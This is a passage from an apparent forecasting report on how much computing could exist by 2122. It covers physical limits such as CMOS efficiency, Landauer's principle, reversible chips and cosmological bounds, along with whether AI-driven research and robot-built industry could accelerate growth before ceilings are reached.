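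Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges many times. The results had a geometric mean of 4.7×10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. Since a multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, the mean corresponds to 2.9×10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4×10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule, so efficiency could improve another 207-fold, with a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation. Forethought still used the 200-fold figure in March 2025.

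The room for improvement depends somewhat on the length of the numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers only doubles the H100's speed, while the quadratic rule predicts a fourfold gain, so the room for improvement is about 400-fold with 8-bit numbers, compared with 200-fold with 16-bit numbers. Research cited by Ho and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and chips would reach the 16-bit limit in the mid-2040s.

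Much of the gain would have to come from lower voltages. Cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce the energy needed to charge wires 49-fold. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so they leak current for longer. Studies of real circuits found that total energy use is lowest at about 0.2 volts.

The industry's own roadmap forecasts much less improvement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) reports that the roadmap shows the energy of a typical logic signal reaching a minimum of about 2×10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030. That is more than ten times the highest energy per switch that the ranges in the table allow. At 300 switches per FLOP, it would give at most about 2×10¹³ 4-bit FLOP per joule, roughly the H100's existing efficiency under the quadratic rule. The 200-fold estimate is therefore a limit on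 what CMOS could do in principle, and nobody has yet planned how to reach it. Cotra's cap of 1.4×10¹⁶ FLOP per joule is about three times the central estimate of 4.7×10¹⁵, but within the range of uncertainty.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum amount of heat that a computer must give off when it erases information, whether it uses transistors or anything that might replace them. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that the basic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference between the cell's two possible states must survive somewhere. If it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. If it disappears into the random motion of atoms, their entropy (a measure of disorder) rises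 by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature *T*, the computer then gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3×10²⁰ erasures. Markov notes that an experiment confirmed this limit, known as Landauer's principle, in 2012.

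Cooling the computer lowers the limit, but on Earth it doesn't save any energy. Even a perfect refrigerator needs so much energy to pump the heat back up to room temperature that the total per erased bit is still *kT* ln 2 with *T* at 300 kelvins. A computer in deep space at 3 kelvins could avoid this and erase 100 times as many bits per joule. But a surface that cold radiates only a hundred-millionth as much heat as one at room temperature, so the computer would need an enormous radiator or have to run very slowly.

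Forethought assumes 8-bit arithmetic to convert bit erasures into FLOP. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 bits to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's best chips, which achieve roughly 10¹³.

Ten erasures is far too few for a conventional circuit. A gate erases about one bit each time it switches, because it overwrites its previous output. Ho and colleagues' range of 30 to 3,000 switches is for 4-bit numbers, so an 8-bit operation would take about 120 to 12,000 switches. This lowers the limit to between 3×10¹⁶ and 3×10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

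The need for reliability lowers the limit on energy efficiency further. Random thermal motion can push a bit over an energy barrier of height *E* with a probability of roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). If the barrier is only *kT* ln 2, that probability is one half, which makes the bit useless as memory. Ho and colleagues expect a reliable transistor to need 10 to 100 times this energy, and a conventional transistor turns nearly all of it into heat. With 120 switches per operation and a tenfold margin, the limit is about 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, or 4.5 orders of magnitude above today's efficiency. The upper ends of both ranges would leave room for only 1.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, less than the central estimate for CMOS.

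Ten erasures per FLOP isn't a true minimum. Most of the work in AI is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number takes part in many multiplications. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about 2 billion FLOP, but at 8 bits per number the two tables contain only 16 million bits. A different kind of computer, which kept all its intermediate results exact and erased only leftovers at the end, could need far less than one erasure per FLOP.

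Landauer's limit also leaves out the energy needed to move data, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. In practice, moving data uses much of the energy in computing. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (1.5×10⁻¹³ joules) for a 16-bit FLOP and about 5,000 for reading a single bit from a separate memory chip. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Even a chip with nearly perfect logic could be hardly more efficient than today's if it had to fetch every number from far away.

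### How reversible computing avoids the limit

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it returns 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input. A NOT gate loses none, since flipping the bit again restores the input. The Toffoli gate performs AND without losing information. It takes three bits, passes on the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original input. Toffoli gates alone are enough to build any computation.

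Landauer saw that a computer could avoid erasure by keeping a record of every step, but he thought the records would quickly fill its memory. His colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which clears the records by undoing each step instead of erasing them. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), this takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation, though Bennett showed in 1989 that slightly more memory could save much of the extra time.

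Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also stop wasting it. When a conventional chip charges a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V*, it loses ½*CV*² as heat, however slowly the signal arrives. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually instead, over a time *τ*. A steady current of *CV*/*τ* then flows through the resistance *R*, and the heat is the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration:

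heat per charge = (*RC*/*τ*) × *CV*²

If the voltage ramp lasts 20 times *RC*, the circuit loses a tenth as much heat as a conventional chip would, and doubling the ramp time halves that loss. The charge flows back into the power supply as the voltage falls.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, argues that reversibility becomes useful long before chips approach Landauer's limit of *kT* ln 2 per erased bit. If an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it has no path to return the charge, so it loses energy on the scale of *CV*², about a million times that limit in today's chips. A circuit therefore has to be reversible to recover most of its energy, even if it still wastes thousands of times the theoretical minimum.

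Running a circuit more slowly reduces its energy loss per cycle only up to a point. Real circuits also lose a fixed amount of energy in every cycle, and they leak energy for as long as the cycle lasts. Below a certain speed, the extra leakage exceeds the energy saved by slowing down.

### The price in speed and hardware

Hannah Earley, who in 2022 calculated exactly how heat depends on speed in a reversible computer, co-founded Vaire Computing, a London company that develops reversible chips. The company's basic argument is that a chip running at half speed uses a quarter of the power, so two of them can do the work of one full-speed chip using half the power (von Hippel, 2025, *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*).

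This trade becomes expensive for large gains. With *n* times as many chips, each running at 1/*n* of the speed, the same amount of computing takes 1/*n* of the power. If total power is fixed, the amount of computing grows only as the square root of the number of chips. Ten times as much computing from the same power station takes 100 times as many chips, and a further 10,000-fold increase would take 100 million times as much hardware.

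Using reversible computing to halve power by doubling the number of chips would lose money today, because it pays only if electricity costs more than twice as much as the hardware. For a 1 GW AI campus, hardware and buildings cost about $6 billion a year and electricity about $700 million. Hardware would have to become about 17 times cheaper relative to electricity before even the first doubling paid for itself. This estimate ignores savings on cooling and power equipment, which would make the change pay off sooner. Such a shift in relative prices is quite possible over a century, and reversible computing would then become attractive just as conventional chips were reaching their limits.

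Reversible circuits also need more components. Thornton writes that most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and that they need several precisely timed power supplies whose voltages rise and fall. Engineers still design most of these circuits by hand. Thornton's software converts ordinary circuit designs automatically, but Thornton expects the resulting circuits to work better for repetitive calculations than in general-purpose processors. This restriction matters less than it once did because AI consists largely of repetitive calculations.

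### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

According to DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, research groups have made about a dozen adiabatic test chips since the 1990s. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. He blames the inductors, the coils that usually store the recovered energy between cycles. Ordinary coils lose too much of that energy, a problem engineers had identified by 1993.

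He proposes using superconducting inductors, which store energy in the motion of the charge carriers and hold much more of it per unit area. He calculates that a reversible version of a 14-watt chip could fit into about one square centimeter, with the inductors at very low temperature. A large AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers of inductors. Manufacturers already stack many layers in flash memory, but nobody has stacked these inductors that way.

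Vaire has come closest to a practical chip. The company said its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn, 2025). In August 2025, Vaire tested a complete chip, Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation. Vaire's Michael Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same piece of silicon (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire's first chip was made with a 22-nanometer process and that its logic consisted of simple parts such as adders. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept, made by a small team with seed funding.

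Ice River's 30% energy saving is a 1.4-fold improvement in efficiency. Boing Boing (2025) quotes Earley as hoping for a 4,000-fold improvement within 10 to 15 years, and reports that Vaire's next power supply should recover 99.97% of its energy. Even if the rest of the chip were perfect, losing 0.03% in each cycle would limit the gain to about 3,300-fold. The target is therefore close to the limit of the planned hardware, and more than 1,000 times what Ice River achieved. I put little weight on the 15-year date. But the prototypes are weak evidence against reversible computing in 2122, because until recently ordinary chips were improving too fast for anyone to invest much in an alternative.

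### Energy and the speed of computing

Reversible computing has no known minimum of heat per operation, but quantum mechanics still limits its speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem concerns how fast a system can change from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1. If the system has average energy *E* above its lowest possible level, the change takes at least π*ħ*/2*E*, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant (1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). So the number of operations per second is at most:

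2*E*/π*ħ*

Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" whose entire mass is available as energy. By *E* = *mc*², that is 9×10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second. The computer's design doesn't change this total, because if the energy is divided among a thousand gates, each gate works a thousandth as fast. A perfectly reversible computer could keep the energy and compute with it again.

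An H100 with its circuit board weighs roughly a kilogram and does about 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s, some 35 orders of magnitude below the bound. Lloyd attributes the gap to ordinary computers having almost all their energy locked up in the mass of their particles and using billions of electrons to represent each bit. Markov asks how anyone would cool a computer that used this energy, and nobody has a practical answer.

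Under the theorem, a gate with one electronvolt of energy (1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules), typical of a chemical bond, could switch at most about 10¹⁵ times per second. The H100's clock runs at 1.83×10⁹ cycles per second. Quantum mechanics would allow a clock about 500,000 times as fast, but heat and wiring prevent it.

### The expansion of the universe

The most distant limit is on the total amount of computation a civilization could ever perform. It comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies away until no signal can pass between them and us. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilization that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam the energy home. The machines can send energy back only from within half the distance to the horizon, a region with an eighth of the volume. Expansion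 also stretches the radiation on its way, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilization can therefore collect 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules.

Landauer's limit determines how many bits that energy can process. An accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, about 3×10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and a computer can't stay colder than that without spending energy. Dividing the total energy by *kT* ln 2 at this temperature gives 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits. Leaving the computers where the matter is and sending only the results home would give about a sixth as many, because each computer would eventually lose contact.

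Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. Their paper doesn't spell out the calculation, but 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits is 399 doublings of a single bit, and 399 doublings of 18 months take 599 years. Starting from one bit overstates the time left, because the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 already do about 5×10²⁹ FLOP a year. At ten bits per FLOP, that is 89 orders of magnitude below the limit. Computing would close that gap in about 440 years if it doubled every 18 months, or in about 215 years if it kept growing 2.6x a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has.

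To reach the bound, the civilization would also have to wait until the universe is extremely cold. At room temperature, the same energy would be enough for only about 10⁸⁸ erasures.

### The forecasters' ceiling of 10⁹⁰

Metaculus reported that some forecasters had an upper limit in mind for the most optimistic predictions. These forecasters noted that, according to Wikipedia, Kurzweil cites an unnamed calculation that the entire mass of the universe could perform about 10⁹⁰ operations per second. The figure appears as "1090" in the published text because the exponent lost its formatting.

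The forecasters' figure is twelve orders of magnitude lower than the rate implied by the best-known calculation of this kind. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* multiplies the energy of all matter within the horizon by the age of the universe and applies the Margolus–Levitin theorem. The result is that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations in its history, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. Dividing the number of operations by the universe's age, roughly 3×10¹⁷ seconds, gives about 10¹⁰² operations per second.

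In Lloyd's calculation, 10⁹⁰ is an amount of memory. Someone may have mistaken it for a speed, or Kurzweil may have relied on a different calculation with more cautious assumptions about how much computation matter can perform. The coincidence is suspicious but doesn't prove a mistake.

This hardly matters for the forecasts, because the highest median that the extrapolating Pro's comment could imply is 3×10⁵⁴ FLOP/s, far below both figures. No one could assemble a universe-sized computer by 2122 either. A signal sent after 2026 can travel at most 48 light-years out if a reply is to arrive by 2122, while the visible universe extends for more than 10 billion. A ceiling that applies to the whole universe is therefore not useful for forecasting the next hundred years.

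### Limits on a single machine

The speed of light has more practical effects on a much smaller scale. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimeters during one cycle of the H100's clock. Signals in a chip's wires travel much more slowly, and Markov writes that they can no longer cross a whole chip in one cycle. A signal needs at least 6,000 cycles to cross a data center one kilometer wide and about 120 million to reach the opposite side of the Earth.

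Delays matter when one part of a calculation has to wait for another. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the serial part of a program, the part that must happen in order, limits the benefit of adding processors. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial, then *N* processors speed up the program by:

1/[*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*]

If a fraction *s* of a program's work is serial, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, however many processors are used. If one millionth of the work is serial, for example, the program can't run more than a million times as fast as it would on a single processor. In 1988 John Gustafson argued that people with bigger computers usually solve bigger problems, such as forecasting the weather on a finer grid. The parallel part then grows with the machine, so the serial part limits the speed-up less.

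Markov considers Gustafson's view too optimistic for very large machines, and cites a result by Fisher from the same year. In *t* steps, a signal can reach a number of processors proportional to *t*³, and each can do at most *t* steps of work, so the machine's total work is at most proportional to *t*⁴. A calculation of 10³⁶ steps therefore takes at least about 10⁹ time steps, however many processors are available, or about 10¹² if they are arranged in a flat layer. Markov regards this as one of the few limits that are reasonably close to what real computers face.

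Slow connections between a machine's parts lower its TOP500 speed, which supports the Pro who thought that building larger unified machines might eventually stop making sense. Slow connections matter less for the total FLOP in a training run, which can last for months.

Training is partly serial, because each adjustment of the model depends on the one before. If every adjustment had to wait for a signal to travel to the other side of the Earth and back, a 100-day run could still make about 65 million adjustments. For computers spread across the width of the Earth's orbit, the number falls to about 4,300. The computers could do more work between exchanges, but they would then be using out-of-date information. Delay therefore probably won't limit the largest training run as long as the computers stay on or near the Earth.

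### Which limits could matter by 2122

Markov advises examining the assumptions behind any limit, because engineers have often found ways around limits, as when they printed features smaller than the wavelength of their lasers. The CMOS estimate assumes digital circuits that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and turn the energy of every switch into heat. Engineers could change any of these. Landauer's limit assumes only that the computer erases information. The bounds from quantum mechanics and cosmology would fail only if present theories of physics were wrong.

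The hardest limits to avoid are also the most distant. The table shows how long computing would take to reach each of them if growth continued uninterrupted. It uses a doubling time of 2.7 years for energy efficiency, growth of 1.5x a year for the speed of a one-kilogram computer, and a doubling time of 18 months for total computing.

| Limit | Room above today's computers | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
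| CMOS transistors | 2.3 orders of magnitude | 21 years |
| Conventional logic, 120 switches per FLOP and a tenfold margin | 4.5 orders | 40 years |
| Landauer's limit, ten erasures per FLOP | 6.5 orders | 58 years |
| Lloyd's bound for one kilogram | 35 orders | 200 years |
| Krauss and Starkman's bound | 89 orders | 440 years |

Only the first three limits could affect a forecast for 2122. Markov considers bounds such as the last two too loose to obstruct practical computers. He has also seen nearer limits overcome, so the date in the first row is the least reliable stopping point. But getting past it would require a new kind of hardware, and getting past the third limit would require reversible computing specifically.

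Under these limits, computers as fast as the two Pros' figures could not operate on Earth without reversible computing. The TOP500 uses 64-bit arithmetic, and by Forethought's way of counting, each 64-bit FLOP erases at least 64 bits. A machine running at the extrapolating Pro's bare median of 3×10³⁶ FLOP/s would therefore give off at least 5.5×10¹⁷ watts at room temperature, about three times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine at the other Pro's ceiling of 10⁴² FLOP/s would need about a two-thousandth of the Sun's output.

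## Whether AI could steepen the curve

The times to reach each physical limit assume that computing keeps improving at about its past pace. The main reason to expect a faster pace is that AI has begun to do research, including research on AI. If that research leads to better AI researchers, or more of them, progress could speed up, and the straight line on a logarithmic chart would bend upward into a J-curve.

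### Three feedback loops and two kinds of compute

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops that could steepen the curve. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways to use finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

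The feedback loops run at very different speeds. A developer can use a better model on the next research problem almost immediately, but a better chip design is of no use until a factory has made the chips. Increasing the supply of chips may first require building a new factory.

Only the second and third loops directly add FLOP. Better software adds to effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Cotra's 2020 report used the idea, converting progress in algorithms into the equivalent increase in training compute. To compare two models, one asks how much more compute a developer would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute rose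 fourfold and raw compute only twofold. (Definitions vary. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), effective compute means the amount of research work that AI can do on the available chips.)

The Metaculus questions about 2122 measure raw computing, so if AI made training a thousand times more efficient, neither answer would directly change. Developers might even lose interest in record-breaking runs. But better software could raise the answers indirectly if developers spent the money it earned on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback in its models as one way to relieve a shortage of computing.

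Forethought estimates that effective compute, which includes software improvements, could rise by 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth. Software accounts for about 12 of these, chip technology for 6 and chip production for 5, so raw computing could rise by only about 11.

The software figure is also probably too high. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, or 100,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP it estimated for a human lifetime of learning. It counted that gap as five orders of magnitude of possible improvement and added four to ten more for learning more efficiently than people do. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, so the same reasoning gives about ten orders of magnitude in total.

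### The condition for acceleration

More research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers each researcher needs half as much computing to run, so the same chips can run two researchers.

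Suppose the number of researchers doubles with each halving. If the next halving takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down. If each halving instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three halvings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months.

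The tipping point is where each step takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Economists express this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the number of researchers doubles along with the technology, the time needed for each doubling changes by a factor of:

2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* is 1, the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that an *r* above 1 could produce hyperbolic growth, while an *r* below 1 makes progress gradually slow.

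The idea production function gives the same condition. If AI does all the research and the amount of research rises in proportion to the technology *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(1−*β*), so growth speeds up as *A* rises whenever *β* is less than 1. In this simple case *r* is 1/*β*, and Bloom and colleagues' *β* of 0.2 for chips gives an *r* of 5. Chip research therefore meets the condition easily, even if it has needed more and more effort.

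The estimates in the first three rows of the table are based on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and the others come from Forethought. The last column uses the formula above.

| Technology | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| AI software, three fields, judged by papers published | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 times |
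| AI software, judged by OpenAI's staff and computing | about 0.96 | 1.03 times |
| AI software, first row adjusted for a fixed amount of computing | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| AI software, Forethought's best guess with fixed computing | 0.5 to 2 | 0.7 to 2 times |
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | about 5 | 0.57 times |
| Computing hardware, long-run history | about 7 | 0.55 times |

The top row suggests rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the average of the three fields. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

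These estimates are weak, however. For two of the three fields, the 90% interval extends well below 1. The example also relies on an estimate that doubling the amount of research more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, and the counts can only be compared with an average rate of software progress.

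A more basic difficulty is that AI researchers have always had more and more computing for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If computing stops growing, adding researchers achieves only a third as much, which gives the third row of the table. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the importance of computing depends greatly on the kind of experiment. In one of their models, researchers can easily substitute for computing, but in another, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so extra researchers are almost useless without extra computing.

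Forethought is more hopeful because researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Nobody has yet settled the question with a good experiment, such as one that randomly assigns researchers different computing budgets and compares their discoveries.

The hardware estimates are far above 1, but applying the formula to them literally gives absurd results. If chips first doubled in two years and each later doubling took 57% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years. One problem is that these estimates measure research in dollars, which pay for laboratories and test equipment as well as people's time, while AI adds mostly to the thinking. The data also come from decades when research effort grew by a few percent a year, so they are a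 poor guide to what would happen if it doubled in a year.

### What forecasters expected and what has happened since

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

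This is a threefold acceleration on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year, not thirtyfold, to meet the condition.

The forecasts give little support for a J-curve in raw computing. Both groups thought physical computing was unlikely to speed up significantly. They expected any rapid acceleration to come mainly from post-training, the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run. When the organizers asked them to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. These numbers are only suggestive because there were so few participants, and METR also found signs that some participants had interpreted the question differently.

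AI has since taken over much more of the work. Chan and colleagues report these figures from Anthropic:

- AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.
- The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

An automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

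Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a job that would take a person a working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers if expert-level AI costs no more to run than present models. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten.

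*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* guesses that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These odds, too, are about AI progress rather than the number of FLOP.

There is much less evidence that AI is speeding up hardware. For chip design, Chan and colleagues cite AlphaChip, a Google system whose developers described its use in 2024. For more efficient training, they cite AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from 2025, but more efficient training only makes better use of existing chips. For chip production, they suggest only that AI could accelerate robotics. The rapid automation of coding is weak evidence that chip research will speed up by a similar amount, because a new transistor or material needs physical experiments, while a developer can test a change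 to a program in minutes.

### Machines that build machines

The chip production loop is part of a broader argument called the industrial explosion. People have to run factories and build new ones, so the labor supply limits how fast industry can grow. If robots could do all of this work, including making more robots, industry could grow much as a population does.

Proponents expect AI to start by directing human workers. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, through more productive workers, better-run companies and more people doing manual jobs. Robots would then take over the work, followed perhaps by much smaller machines that can copy themselves faster.

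One estimate of the speed compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Proponents think AI management could shorten this to about a year. A second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost and, after several corrections, also comes to about a year. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

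The doubling time could then shrink as manufacturers gained experience. Proponents estimate from the learning curves of other industries that the growth rate of the robot population would double after the population itself had doubled one to five times. They use animals as a guide to the fastest possible rate. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, though making more robots would also require building chip factories.

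If self-building industry doubled the number of AI chips every year and each year's chips were 1.35x better, total AI computing would grow 2.7x a year, almost the same as the latest measured rate of 2.6x. This would not steepen the recent curve, but it could sustain that growth after AI's share of the world's resources stops rising, when the rate would otherwise fall to perhaps 1.4x a year.

Economists disagree about which kind of automation matters most. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research might not do so by itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one field speed up research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully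 automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. The result reflects the strength of the feedback in their equations, which include no physical limits, so it doesn't forecast how much computing will be available.

The robots would also reach a carrying capacity. Proponents calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as people have built. But collecting that much power with panels that are 25% efficient would take more area than all the land on Earth. Panels on 5% of the land would power about 3×10¹² robots. Although this ceiling is about thirty times lower, robots doubling in number every year would reach it only five years sooner, in 25 years instead of 30.

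### Experiments, factories and permits

Even if AI speeds up research, the physical work in chip development limits how much faster the whole process can go. Suppose a new generation of chips takes four years, half for design and half for building equipment and testing production. If AI reduced the design time to zero, new generations would arrive only twice as often. To go beyond that, AI would have to speed up the building and testing too.

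Even the software loop has some slow steps. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can keep improving a model between runs. They also expect new technologies to need time for experiments, regulatory approval and building supply chains for specialized materials. Chip making has all of these problems, as the industry's slow move to larger photomasks shows.

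These delays are a strong argument against a sudden jump in chip supply by 2030. Like other temporary bottlenecks, they are a much weaker argument against one by 2122. AI-run factories could also get faster at building other factories.

Governments could also slow the loops deliberately. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause automated research in particular data centers. International agreements would need ways to check that countries comply. Such limits could prevent a J-curve while still allowing growth. Forethought suggests that governments might aim for steady exponential growth, tightening the rules when progress seems too fast and relaxing them when it seems too slow, as many did with COVID restrictions.

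### Reaching the same ceiling sooner

Whatever *r* is today, it has to fall as a technology approaches its physical limits, because no amount of research can improve the technology beyond them. A J-curve would then turn into an S-curve with a steeper middle. If density doubled every two years, a flat layer of transistors would reach the density limit set by the spacing of atoms in 23 years. With the accelerating doublings that the formula gives for GPUs, it would reach the same limit in less than five years.

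AI could help people get past some ceilings, for instance by making reversible chips practical or building solar-powered computers in space, but growth would continue only as far as the next ceiling.

Faster growth may make little difference to the amount of computing in 2122. Forethought's estimates imply that raw computing on Earth could grow by about 11 orders of magnitude. Total computing would reach that limit by about 2053 if it kept growing 2.6x a year, by about 2089 at 1.5x, and by 2037 if AI somehow raised growth to tenfold a year. With this limit, AI feedback would raise the 2122 figure only if growth would otherwise average less than about 1.3x a year.

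## What growth rates and ceilings imply for 2122

Faster growth reaches a ceiling sooner but does not raise it. The state of computing in 2122 therefore depends on whether growth reaches a ceiling before then. The dates, power needs and prices below are this report's own calculations from published inputs, not forecasts by the sources named.

### When supply would level off

By Forethought's estimates, computing on Earth has room to grow by about 11 orders of magnitude, six from more efficient chips and five from more energy. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add another nine, for a total of 20. If computing grows at a constant rate and then stops abruptly, it reaches the ceiling after:

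years = orders of magnitude of room / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The table applies this to five growth rates: the extrapolating Pro's three, the 1.35x a year the same Pro assumed for price-performance, and the recent 2.6x growth in the stock of AI chips. It starts from 2025, when Forethought made its estimates.

| Growth per year | Room of 11 orders (Earth) | Room of 20 orders (the whole Sun) |
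|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 97 years (2122) | 176 years (2201) |
| 1.35x | 84 years (2109) | 153 years (2178) |
| 1.53x | 60 years (2085) | 108 years (2133) |
| 1.74x | 46 years (2071) | 83 years (2108) |
| 2.6x | 27 years (2052) | 48 years (2073) |

If growth averages less than 1.3x a year, computing won't reach the ceiling on Earth by 2122, so the growth rate will determine how much is available. Faster growth would reach that ceiling, which would then set the amount. Above about 1.6x a year, computing would reach even the limit set by the Sun's output before 2122.

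The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 can do about 5×10²⁹ FLOP a year, so 11 more orders of magnitude would give 5×10⁴⁰ FLOP a year. If the largest training run still used a five-hundredth of a year's supply, as GPT-6 Astra's did, it would take 10³⁸ FLOP. The Pros' reasoning happens to give the same figure if growth in training compute had slowed in 2025 to the pace of chip price-performance. If it slowed in 2040 instead, the largest run would take 4×10⁴¹ FLOP, or eight years of all the computing on Earth. A run that large would be possible only if people built computers in space or got past the limit on energy efficiency.

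The figure of 11 is rough because Forethought rounded down both of its components, which add up to 12 without rounding. An extra order of magnitude delays reaching the ceiling by nine years if growth is 1.3x a year, and by five years if it is 1.53x.

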